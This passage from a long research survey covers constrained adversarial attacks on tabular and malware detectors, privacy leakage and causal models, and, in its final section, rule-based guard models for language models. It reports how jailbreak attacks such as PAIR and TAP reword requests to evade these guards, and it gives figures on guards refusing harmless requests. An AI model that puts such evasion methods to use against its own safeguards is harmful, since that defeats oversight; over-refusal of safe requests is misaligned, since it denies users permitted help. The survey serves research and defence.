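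The result also depends on the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues designed another that changes a single feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for gradient descent, and the solver could repair almost all of those that did. In earlier experiments, they had required the attack to obey the rules at every step, but it sometimes got stuck in a small group of valid records cut off from the rest.

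### Attacks that search for valid records

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, let the attack cross the gaps between such islands. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, tries to maximise

L(x) − Σ penaltyᵢ(x),

where L is the model's error and each penalty is zero if rule i holds and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. A web address's hostname cannot be longer than the whole address, for example, so the penalty could be the number of extra characters. The attack can pass through impossible records on its way to a valid one. After each step, it also recalculates any feature that the others determine.

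If CAPGD fails, the full attack, CAA, tries a slower genetic search that mutates and recombines candidate records. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one network design, RLN, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that also penalises broken rules. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as a failure.

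| Records | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA | CAA after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| Loan applications | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Intensive-care patients | 77.5 | 77.3 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| Botnet traffic | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Windows malware | 95.0 | – | – | 94.0 | 96.0 |

The rules hindered a weak attack on the phishing detector but did not make the detector robust. CPGD barely reduced its accuracy, while CAPGD, attacking the same network under the same rules, reduced it to 12.6%. Adversarial training, which needs no knowledge of loans, raised accuracy on attacked loan applications from zero to 63.0%.

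The rules look more promising on botnet traffic. There are 360 of them, including one that prevents an attacker from reducing the number of connections, and gradient attacks failed completely. But when Simonetto and colleagues extended the genetic search from 100 to 1,000 rounds, RLN's accuracy fell to zero, while two other network designs stayed robust. The same rules applied to all the networks, so the rules alone cannot explain the difference.

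Testers cannot avoid this work by running an ordinary attack and discarding the impossible records. In their larger comparison, Simonetto and colleagues found that for networks with standard training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict robustness to attacks that obey them.

Later attacks have improved the search. *CaFA* (2025) learns rules from data, uses a logic solver to repair altered records, and finds more valid attacks with less effort than CPGD or the genetic search. The method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) fools networks about as often as ordinary gradient descent, and its rule violations are roughly a tenth as large as the next-best method's.

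### Scores that can only rise

Knowledge about the attacker is more useful when designers build it into the model. Someone who wants to disguise malware can easily add harmless code but cannot easily remove the code that does the damage. A perturbation budget does not describe this attacker well. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that the victim never looks at the program's code, so a large change works as well for the attacker as a small one.

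Suppose a detector gives an app 3 points for sending premium-rate text messages, 2 for reading contacts and −4 for containing a popular game library, and flags any app with at least 2 points. A malicious app with the first two features scores 5. If its author adds the game library, the score falls to 1 and the detector no longer flags the app. If the designer forbids negative weights, adding the library or any other feature cannot bring the score below 5.

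A detector whose score never falls when a feature value rises is called monotonic. Gimenez and colleagues state what it needs to be robust. Let φ(P) be the feature values of program P, f the detector's score and τ the threshold for flagging a program. First, the attacker must be unable to lower any feature value, so that φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) whenever the attacker can turn P into P′. Second, the detector must be monotonic, so that f(u) ≤ f(v) whenever u ≤ v in every feature. Then if the detector flags P,

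f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ,

so it also flags P′. The proof sets no limit on how much the attacker adds, and it holds even if the attacker knows the detector's features and weights. Unlike most rule-based defences in the earlier sections, a monotonic detector therefore gives a guarantee that does not depend on the attacker's search being weak.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector on suitably transformed features. The proof offers little help in finding those features, because it constructs them from the scores of a detector that is already robust.

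The same idea can make evasion expensive rather than impossible. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes a classifier whose suspicion score for an account can only fall as the account gains followers. An attacker who wants to lower the score through this feature then has to buy more followers.

### The accuracy cost

A monotonic detector cannot count any feature as evidence that an app is benign. In the example, a legitimate game that sends premium-rate messages and reads contacts would score 1 with the original weights and pass. Without negative weights, it would score 5 and be wrongly flagged.

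Gimenez and colleagues measured how much monotonicity reduces detection performance on Windows programs, using 40 features they chose because attackers would find them hard to reduce. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one. Monotonicity lowered it from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network and from 92.3% to 76.2% for a model built from decision trees. An ordinary random forest with the same features reached 94.6% and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the malware tested. Gimenez and colleagues considered this the best compromise, although it comes with no guarantee.

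*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a detector called MalSets that reduces this drawback. MalSets uses a network to convert the name of each feature in an app, such as a permission, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the highest number across the app's features. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it can't lower the score. This holds whatever form the network takes, so the network can learn more complex patterns than a model with only positive weights.

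They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to the end of 2024. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code taken from harmless apps. "Evaded" is the percentage of detected malware that this attack successfully disguised.

| Type of detector | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: evaded | Monotonic: F1 | Monotonic: evaded |
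|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 100 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 100 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100 | 13.1 | 0 |
| Maximum over features (MalSets) | 48.1 | 96.5 | 38.4 | 0 |

The F1 scores are for unattacked apps. MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary neural network but a fifth lower than its own unconstrained version. But when the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps also entered the monthly updates, the unconstrained version's score fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 against a more persistent attacker, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

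The malware network in the previous table kept 94% accuracy against small changes, whereas in these results an attacker free to add code evaded ordinary Android detectors almost every time. The programs and features differ, but much of the network's apparent robustness probably comes from the limit on the size of the changes.

### Evasions that remain

The guarantee fails if an attacker can lower a feature value. For example, many detectors use the share of a file's characters that are of a certain kind. If 40 of 100 characters are of that kind, adding 100 others lowers the share from 40% to 20%. Gimenez and colleagues tested a monotonic network with EMBER, a standard feature set that includes such shares. The network withstood their attacks on only 71.5% of the malware, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and it was also less accurate.

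An attacker can also replace one command with an equivalent one, such as CreateFile with CreateFileEx. This lowers the count of the first command but leaves the combined count of the two unchanged. Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT system learns to combine features in this way from examples of attacks. With the EMBER features, it withstood 96.0% of attacks, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of change represented in its training examples.

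Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or disguise malicious features. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotonic classifiers were the strongest against insertions but did worse against unrestricted attacks than classifiers trained to withstand both insertions and deletions. Monotonicity also doesn't prevent poisoning of the training data, and attackers don't need to disguise malware that the detector already misses.

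### When a rule rejects valid inputs

Some rules are true by definition. A hostname is part of a web address, so it cannot be longer than the address. Rules based on physical laws and file formats can be nearly as dependable. A car cannot be in two distant cities within a minute, and a program cannot run if its file lacks the parts the operating system needs to load it. Even technical rules can depend on circumstances. The botnet rules limit packets to 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet, but some networks are set up to carry larger ones. In their main text, Sheatsley and colleagues describe NTP as using only UDP, but in their appendix they give it as an example of a service that can use both TCP and UDP.

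Rules learned from data are riskier because they can exclude inputs that are possible but missing from the data. If the training data happen to include no TCP connection without a SYN flag, "UDP or flag" is kept as a rule. The system will then reject a real TCP connection whose opening packet was sent before recording began. The loan rules limit each feature to the range seen in training, so they would reject an applicant with a higher income than anyone in the training data. One rule that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from the network data described a pattern of connection errors found almost only in probe attacks, so it reflects those attacks rather than the protocol.

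They measured the problem by learning rules from the training records alone and applying them to genuine test records. The rules rejected 1.7% of the network connections and 0.45% of the web pages. On a network with a million connections a day, the 1.7% rate would mean 17,000 false rejections. False rules can also make a model look more robust than it is, because a test that uses them will exclude some attacks that an attacker could carry out. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest using broken rules to choose which traffic to inspect, so that a false rule would waste an analyst's time but not block a legitimate connection.

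## Known structure and the leakage of training data

Rules about packets and hostnames restrict what an attacker can feed into a model, but they do not hide whose records the model was trained on. Researchers who use prior knowledge to protect training data have mostly relied on causal knowledge (which features cause an outcome) or structural knowledge (how photographs behave under small shifts and rotations) rather than logical rules. They have found some evidence that known structure reduces leakage, but almost none that logical rules do.

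### Predicting from causes alone

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict lung disease from records of each patient's smoking history, home district and cough medicine prescriptions. All three help predict the disease, so an ordinary network would use them all. In *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) propose using only the direct causes, which in this example means smoking.

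The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, which experts can draw or an algorithm can estimate from data. A causal model here uses only the features with an arrow directly to the outcome, while an associational model uses all the features. To predict a disease, for example, the causal model uses smoking but ignores cough medicine, which is a good clue but an effect of the disease. Another hospital may prescribe cough medicine to anyone with a cold, while the link from smoking to the disease should hold at both hospitals.

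The privacy argument concerns how much one record can change the model. Suppose nearly all the patients from the northern district happen to be ill, so the associational model treats "north" as a sign of illness. If the hospital swaps one of them for a healthy non-smoker from the north, the pattern weakens and the model's weight for the district changes. The causal model has no weight for the district, and the new patient changes it little because it already predicts that non-smokers are healthy.

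Tople and colleagues turn this into a statement about differential privacy. Let Δ be the largest total change in a model's parameters when the hospital replaces one training record. Adding Laplace noise of scale b to the parameters then gives

ε = Δ / b.

If Δ is 0.5 for the associational model and 0.2 for the causal one, noise of scale 1 gives ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. The bound of Yeom and colleagues then limits a membership attacker's advantage to 0.65 against the associational model and 0.22 against the causal one. The main theorem is that, for the same noise, the causal model's ε is never larger than the associational model's. The paper calls this a stronger guarantee, but the theorem allows the two ε values to be equal and does not quantify any difference between them.

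The theorem also needs several assumptions. The data must include every direct cause of the outcome, and the relationship between causes and outcome must be the same for all records. The best possible predictor must be among the causal models under consideration, and the training set must be large. The loss function must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single lowest point. Deep networks do not have such a loss, so the theorem does not cover them. The replacement record must also follow the causal relationship, whereas ordinary differential privacy must hold for any replacement, including a patient with a mistaken diagnosis.

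Some of the benefit may have little to do with causes. The proof relies on the causal models being a subset of the associational ones, and a model with fewer features generally has less room to fit individual records, whichever features are removed. In *Modeling Neural Networks with Privacy Using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) required the layers of their networks to trace the solution of a differential equation, a restriction that contains no facts about the application. On four image collections, these networks showed up to two times lower membership risk than ordinary ones at comparable accuracy, partly because they overfitted less. Causal knowledge adds a reason to drop particular features, which is that their link with the outcome may not hold elsewhere.

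### Membership attacks with and without a change of population

Tople and colleagues prove that a membership attacker's advantage against a causal model falls to zero with unlimited training data. This holds even if the non-members come from a different population, as long as the causes affect the outcome in the same way in both populations.

The experiments used data simulated from four published probability models with known causes and between 11 and 37 variables. In one of these, Child, the task was to predict an X-ray report. The causal model was a table with the probability of each outcome for every combination of its causes. The associational model was a neural network with three hidden layers that used all the other variables. Because the two models differ in type as well as in features, it is harder to attribute the results to causality alone. The attacker had some of the real training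 data and used it to train a small network to separate members from non-members by the target model's confidence.

When members and non-members came from the same population, the causal model had an advantage only on small datasets. With 1,000 or 2,000 records from Child, the neural network overfitted, and the attack was right more than 60% of the time against it, compared with slightly over 50% against the causal model. With about 10,000 records or more, the attack did no better than guessing against either model.

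The difference was much larger when the non-members came from a new population. To create this population, the researchers randomly changed all the probabilities except those linking the outcome to its causes. Attack accuracy against the neural network reached about 80% with 50,000 records and rose with more data. Accuracy against the causal model stayed below 60% and fell to 50% with more than 100,000 records.

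A test on coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result. In the training images, digits from 0 to 4 were mostly red and digits from 5 to 9 mostly green, with 10% exceptions in one group of images and 20% in another. In the test, 90% of the images broke the pattern. An ordinary network trained to separate low digits from high ones relied on colour, so its accuracy fell from 87% in training to 16% in the test, and the membership attack on it was 66% accurate. A network trained by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every group, was 70% accurate in training and 69% in the test, and the attack on it was only 53% accurate.

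These attacks partly measure how easily two populations can be told apart, rather than membership itself. An attacker who knows a digit's colour and label could ignore the model and guess "member" whenever the colour fits the training pattern. If the two training groups are the same size, this guess is right for 85% of members and 90% of non-members, or 87.5% overall, which beats the attack on either network. A low attack score for the causal model shows that its outputs do not reveal which population a record came from. It is weaker evidence about whether an attacker could tell a patient in the training data from a similar patient at the same hospital. In that comparison, the causal model's advantage disappeared as the data grew.

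The paper also examines what happens when the causal graph is wrong. A simple algorithm found the true causes in all four simulations, so errors were added by hand. The table shows the results, in percentages, for Sachs, one of the four simulations, with non-members from the new population.

| Features used | Prediction accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two true causes | 79 | 50 |
| Two true causes and one other feature | 75 | 52 |
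| Two true causes and two other features | 68.8 | 61 |
| All variables, in a neural network | 73 | 76 |

One mistake did little harm, and even with two the attack was less successful than against the neural network. But these mistakes only added features. The theory requires the data to contain every cause, and the experiment did not test what happens when one is missing, which could easily be the case in hospital records.

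Average attack accuracy is also a poor measure of harm. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that most people an attacker might ask about are not in the training data. If a share p of them are, the share of "member" verdicts that are correct is

p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR ),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose the 66% attack on the coloured digits is equally accurate for members and non-members. With p = 10%, only about 18% of the records it flags are members. For 95% of its verdicts to be right, the true positive rate would have to be 171 times the false positive rate.

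Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions and may lead model owners to adopt stronger defences than necessary. But they set a strict standard for what counts as a serious threat. An insurer might act on a suspicion with only 60% certainty, and an attacker with reason to suspect a particular person starts with a much higher prior probability of membership, p.

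The results for causal models above give only average accuracy, whereas researchers now measure risk by how many members an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate, according to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025). An attack with an average accuracy of 50% could still expose a few records like those that Long and colleagues found.

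### Why good generalisation is not enough

According to *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023), most later work on causal models and privacy has also focused on membership inference. The reasoning is that causal models generalise better and overfitting makes these attacks easier.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, found that this reasoning can fail. They trained networks on digits and clothing images rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, and used images at 0 and 90 degrees as non-members. Random-Match, which trains the network to represent any two images of the same class alike, was more accurate than IRM on the new angles but also easier to attack.

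A model that classifies new images more accurately can leak more about its training data. Suppose two models both have an error of 0.1 on every training image. Model A classifies 70% of new images correctly, also with an error of 0.1, but gets the other 30% badly wrong, with an error of 2. Model B classifies 90% of new images correctly, but less confidently, with an error of 0.4, and gets the rest wrong. An attacker who guesses that an image was not in the training data whenever its error exceeds 0.2 identifies every new image with model B, but only 30% of them with model A.

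Attack accuracy was more closely related to how well the networks had learned stable features, such as the shape of a digit regardless of its angle. Perfect-Match learned these features best and was the hardest to attack. It was also more accurate than ordinary training when both had the same differential privacy guarantee. But Perfect-Match requires knowing which images show the same object at different angles. Mahajan and colleagues treat it as an ideal because real datasets seldom contain this information. On chest X-rays they instead used pairs made by altering a single image, but they could not measure stable features there and drew no conclusion about them.

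They also tested attribute inference. They coloured about 70% of the digits in a way linked to the digit's class, and an attacker who saw only the network's output probabilities had to tell whether an image was coloured. The attack was right 97.7% of the time after ordinary training, 97.9% after IRM and 69.9% after Perfect-Match. The paper takes 50% as the score for guessing. However, if 70% of the images in the attack were also coloured, always answering "coloured" would score about 70%, so Perfect-Match may have given the attacker no useful information. IRM, which had seemed to protect against membership inference on the coloured digits of 2020, gave no protection here.

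The gains were smaller on medical images. An attack to identify which of three sources a chest X-ray came from was 61.8% accurate after ordinary training and 57.1% accurate after the most private method, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

Tople and colleagues prove that a causal model makes it impossible to infer features that are not causes, because the output does not depend on such a feature, so an attacker cannot try out different values to see which one fits. Correlation can still leak information. If the disease model's output suggests that a patient smokes, and smoking is more common among men, the output is also evidence about the patient's sex. The theorem does not protect a sensitive feature that is itself a cause, such as a gene that affects the right dose of a drug. A good causal model has to use that gene, much as the income models of Kabir and colleagues had to use marital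 status.

### Inferring facts about the whole training set

In distribution inference, attackers try to learn properties of the training data as a whole, such as the share of women or the average age. A company might study a competitor's recommendation system to learn which products sell best, or an attacker might examine an organisation's security model to learn which flaws its computers have. Differential privacy does not guarantee that such facts stay hidden, because it limits only how much any one person's data can affect the model's output. If 70% of the people in a large dataset are women, removing one person leaves that share almost unchanged.

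*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent et al., 2022) traces this leakage to differences in the relationship between features and labels, to models that cannot represent the true relationship, and to a shortage of training data. Better modelling or more data can help with the last two but makes the first worse. For example, a shop might train a model to predict who will buy a surfboard. Sales rise in July in the northern hemisphere and fall in the southern, so a model that learns this pattern perfectly also reveals which hemisphere the shop's customers live in.

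Causal learning can reduce leakage if the causes work the same way everywhere and only other correlations differ. To test this, Hartmann and colleagues simulated four parties who pool their data, with an attacker trying to tell whether the fourth took part. Each record had a cause, an outcome and an effect of the outcome, and the effect was noisiest in the fourth party's data. The best linear predictor gives the effect a weight of 0.33 if all four parties contribute and 0.40 if the fourth stays out. A predictor that uses only the cause gives the cause a weight of 1 in both cases.

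The attacks were much less successful against a network that used only the cause. IRM, which had to infer the structure from the data, gave much of the same protection. Neither gave complete protection, because with limited data even the causal network's weights depend slightly on who contributed. Both were also less accurate on the original population, where the effect helps predict the outcome. The researchers used only synthetic data and made the parties differ only in the part that a causal model ignores.

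Some results in *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) suggest that causal models may not always prevent leakage on real data. In one test, an attacker tried to infer the ratio of men to women in a collection of celebrity photographs. Its average accuracy was 85.3% against ordinary networks and 88.3% against networks with adversarial training for changes of up to 8 brightness levels. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes a network concentrate on features with a real connection to the task, and sex was one of those features. Against networks trained for changes of up to 16 levels, the attacker's accuracy fell to 58.9%, but those networks were also worse at their task. If the paper's explanation is right, a causal model would have the same problem whenever the secret concerns one of the causes.

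Differential privacy didn't help much either. On census data, the attack was 82.5% accurate without differential privacy. When the attacker trained practice models with the same private method as the target, accuracy was 86.4% at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12.

The most effective defence in that paper relies on simple knowledge: the fact the owner wants to hide. If a dataset contains 700 women and 300 men, the owner can discard 400 of the women at random and train on an even split. An attacker can then learn nothing about the original ratio from the model. This works only for a few properties that the owner has thought of in advance, and in this example it discards 40% of the data. Overfitting also reduced distribution inference in the tests, but it would make membership inference easier.

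### Image features that need no private data

Differentially private training adds noise to everything a network learns, including information that isn't private. The early layers of an image network typically learn to detect edges and textures, which appear in nearly all photographs. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, asked whether people could supply these features by hand, so the network would have less to learn from private images.

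They used an existing design called ScatterNet, which applies a fixed series of filters to each image. The filters respond to patterns at particular sizes and angles, and small shifts or rotations of the image barely change the result. Nothing in ScatterNet comes from the private data, so using it doesn't weaken privacy. ScatterNet turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 features. They then trained a simple linear classifier on these features, using the method of Abadi and colleagues.

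The table compares the results with those of networks that earlier researchers trained on raw pixels with the same ε. In the last column, a small network replaces the linear classifier on top of the ScatterNet features. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Images | ε | Network trained from pixels | ScatterNet, linear classifier | ScatterNet, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.2 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
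| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

The best earlier private network for CIFAR-10 reached 66.2% accuracy with ε = 7.53, and the linear classifier matched it with ε = 2.6. At the lower ε, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 13, down from about 1,860.

The result is surprising because the linear classifier has more parameters to train than the networks it beat, and noise usually does more damage when there are more parameters. Tramèr and Boneh explain it by the speed of learning. Private training has to proceed in small steps and can take only a limited number of them before it uses up its privacy budget. With good features, the classifier gets close to its best accuracy within that number. (Like most earlier work, the comparison ignores the privacy cost of trying many training settings on the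 same data.)

Fixed features also limit accuracy. Without privacy protection, the linear classifier reached only 71.1% on CIFAR-10, so privacy lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points and the simplicity of the method lowered it far more. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that a network trained from pixels would need about ten times as much private data to outperform the linear classifier. They reached 92.7% at ε = 2 with features that a network had already learned from public ImageNet photographs without their labels.

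Private training has improved since then, and researchers have moved to larger networks. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for the standard private method. That is well above what ScatterNet's linear classifier achieves without privacy, though ordinary training without privacy exceeds 95%. Comparisons depend heavily on whether a method uses outside data, so *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) provides tests and a public leaderboard for both cases.

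Hand-designed filters are therefore no longer the best option for ordinary photographs. They worked because they supplied good features, and *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) reviews evidence that such features remain essential to private learning, whether they come from people, public data or synthetic images. Hand-designed features may still be useful where no similar public data exist, as with some medical scans. They also avoid the need for public pretraining, which does not protect the people in the public photographs.

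This is the clearest case in which prior knowledge improves a formal privacy guarantee at a given accuracy. But the knowledge concerns images in general rather than any particular domain, and none of it is expressed as logical rules. The protection still comes from the noise, and the features only reduce how much accuracy is lost to it.

### Synthetic records that obey the rules

Logical rules play a part in generating synthetic data. A hospital that cannot share its records may train a generator to produce artificial patients with similar statistics. Generators often produce impossible records, such as a patient whose minimum blood pressure is higher than the maximum.

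*Knowledge-Refined Deep Neural Networks for Real-World Applications* (Stoian, 2025) corrects generated records that break known rules by adding a layer to the end of the generator. If the generator gives a lowest pressure of 90 and a highest of 80, the layer could raise the highest to 90. It can enforce any set of linear inequalities, and a later version also handles alternatives, such as "either the patient is an adult or the dose is below 50". Every record that leaves the layer satisfies the rules.

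Stoian treats privacy and agreement with background knowledge as separate requirements. A generator can meet either one without the other. If it copied its training records, it would satisfy every true rule about patients but expose every patient in those records. If it chose every value at random, without looking at any patient data, it would be perfectly private but would constantly break the rules.

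The two requirements are compatible, however, because differential privacy still holds after any processing that does not use the private data again. A hospital can therefore train a generator with differential privacy and then apply public rules to its output without increasing ε. But correcting the output can distort its statistics. If the layer always corrects violations by raising the highest pressure, the synthetic patients will have higher blood pressure on average than the real ones.

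Kamino, a system from 2021, applies the rules while it generates the data. It fills in each record one column at a time, using models trained with differential privacy to predict each column from the earlier ones. It lowers the probability of any value that would break a rule, and excludes the value if the rule has no exceptions. The rules can also connect records, for example by requiring two people with the same postcode to live in the same town. Following the rules makes the synthetic table more useful, but the privacy guarantee again comes from the noise in training.

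The argument changes if the rules come from private data. Suppose a bank publishes synthetic loan applications with the rule that income never exceeds $412,000, the highest income in its records. The rule reveals one customer's exact income, no matter how much noise the bank added to the generator.

A rule without numbers can also leak training data. Applied to hospital records, the rule-learning algorithm that Sheatsley and colleagues used for network traffic might keep the rule "no patient under 18 has this disease" until a single child with the disease appears. Anyone who knows that none of the other young patients has the disease can then tell from the missing rule that the child is in the data. Because adding this one record is certain to change the published rules, the procedure does not satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε. The hospital would have to take its rules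 from public knowledge or add randomness to how it learns them.

### Logical rules and the missing privacy tests

There seems to be no published test of whether adding logical rules to a network makes membership or attribute inference harder. Corallo and colleagues planted backdoors in matched networks with and without a logic program. One could start by running a membership attack on such a pair, which would show fairly directly how the logic program affects membership inference.

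Logical rules might reduce leakage by supplying regularities that a network would otherwise have to learn from individual records, but they might also give an attacker a new clue, so the overall effect is hard to predict. Melacci and colleagues train their network to lower the constraint loss on its training images. If that loss is 0.02 on those images and 0.10 on new ones, an attacker who knows the rules can guess that an image was in the training set whenever its loss is low. Unlike the usual attack on a model's error, this one does not require the correct label. It could also expose people whose unlabeled images were used only for the constraint loss. Nobody appears to have measured whether such a gap in constraint loss exists.

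The extra detectors pose a more definite privacy problem. KEMLP uses 19 networks to classify road signs. If a hospital trained 19 networks on the same patients, each with a guarantee of ε = 0.5, simply adding the privacy losses would give a total of 9.5. More careful accounting could lower that figure, but each additional detector trained on the same people would still add to the loss. Detectors trained on public data would avoid this.

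Auxiliary labels can also reveal sensitive facts about the person in a new input. A system that reports "takes insulin" lets anyone who knows the rule "people who take insulin have diabetes" infer the diagnosis, even if the system never outputs it. Attribute detectors can also make overlearned attributes explicit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) distinguishes hard concepts, which are true or false, from soft ones, which are probabilities. Studies it cites found that soft scores can reveal information about the final answer beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. For example, a score of 0.91 for "has wings" might indicate one species and 0.93 another. This makes a model's decisions harder to explain. The studies did not involve a privacy attack, but the scores could also carry information about a person's identity or race. Rounding each score to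 yes or no would remove much of this information, though the pattern of answers may still identify someone.

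## Written rules around language models

Rules about road signs link a short list of possible answers to features anyone can check, such as colour and shape. A language model can receive any text, and people often disagree about whether a text is harmful. Many language models now work as agents that call software tools to send email, move money or edit records. Researchers have put written rules around both language models and these agents, partly using methods already used in vision. How well the rules work depends heavily on the source of the facts they are applied to.

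### From harm scores to one verdict

A guard model reads a user's request or a language model's answer and estimates whether it is unsafe. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) builds one from existing classifiers that score a text for categories such as self-harm and sexual content, and for being unsafe in general. Some of its rules link categories to each other (instructions for self-harm are a form of self-harm), and others link a category to the verdict (self-harm is unsafe). A Markov logic network, like the one CARE uses, combines the weighted rules with the scores.

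Take one rule of each kind, "instructions ⇒ self-harm" and "self-harm ⇒ unsafe", each with weight 2. Suppose the classifiers give a text 0.9 for instructions, 0.4 for self-harm and 0.3 for unsafe. The three statements have eight combinations of true and false. The score of a combination is the product of the classifiers' probabilities for it, multiplied by e² for each rule it satisfies. If all three statements are true, the score is

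0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 × e⁴ ≈ 5.9.

If only "instructions" is true, the first rule fails and the score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × e² ≈ 2.8. The four combinations that include "unsafe" add up to about 8.7 and the other four to about 7.2, so the probability of "unsafe" is 8.7 / 15.9, or about 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags a text that the general classifier would have let through at 0.3. It does so because of the high score for "instructions". With 0.1 in its place, the probability would be about 0.40.

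Kang and Li compare guards by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones and equals 1 if the ranking is perfect. Averaged over six collections of texts, R²-Guard scored 0.869 and LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model without rules, scored 0.772. A fairer baseline, which uses R²-Guard's classifiers but takes the highest category score as the verdict, scored 0.816, so the reasoning step added about 0.05. Reasoning took almost no extra time once Kang and Li had split the categories into small groups.

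The next table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each guard flagged. PAIR and TAP are attacks that may reword the request.

| Guard | No attack | Average of six other attacks | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 82.4 | 61.9 | 49.1 | 10.1 |
| Highest category score | 88.3 | 74.7 | 55.7 | 27.8 |
| R²-Guard | 100 | 98.7 | 58.1 | 37.5 |

These figures look better than they are, because the test contained only unsafe requests and so could not measure false alarms. This matters because a rule such as "self-harm ⇒ unsafe" always holds when the verdict is "unsafe", so rules with positive weights can raise the general classifier's probability of "unsafe" but never lower it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging more texts of every kind. The precision-recall figures do account for false alarms, but Kang and Li give them only for texts without an attack.

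R²-Guard also lost most of its lead under PAIR. Kang and Li reply that a reworded request may be less harmful, in which case the guard is right to let it pass. The most closely targeted attack was aimed at a small imitation of R²-Guard, as in the KEMLP tests, and R²-Guard itself still flagged 97.3% of the requests.

The comparison with LlamaGuard is also two years old. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a small guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.3 on tests of harmful answers, while a larger one that first writes out its reasoning averaged 76.6. The larger guard reasons in ordinary language rather than with logical rules, but the result shows that a guard without explicit reasoning can be a strong competitor.

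### Sound logic and doubtful facts

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability of 16 statements about a request and its answer, such as "the answer refuses". From these estimates, a logic program calculates the probability that the answer gives harmful help, or that it refuses a harmless request. The table shows results for 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, as graded by another language model.

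| Method | Harmful help with unsafe requests (%) | Refusals of safe requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0 | 33.2 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| PL-Guard | 0.5 | 14.4 |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer, compared with 12 for the judge, but it refused 36 safe requests, compared with the judge's 13. The rules made PL-Guard more cautious than the judge, but these figures don't show whether a judge with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

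One of PL-Guard's mistakes involved a request about obtaining another person's official record. The language model gave "harmful request" a probability of 0.060 and "harmful answer" 0.107. The program multiplied them, got 0.006 and allowed the answer. The logic was correct, but the probabilities it received did not reflect the risk to the other person's privacy. Chatterji and colleagues add that the answer only pointed to the responsible government office, which is arguably safe. People are more likely to disagree about whether an answer is harmful than about whether a sign is an octagon.

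A model's judgement of facts can also change for irrelevant reasons. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that guard models can change their verdict when retrieved documents are added to the text they are judging. Making one model reason longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers.

### Rules about what an agent does

A rule about actions can often be checked against more reliable facts than a rule about harm. For example, an airline's database records whether a flight has departed, so no language model has to judge it.

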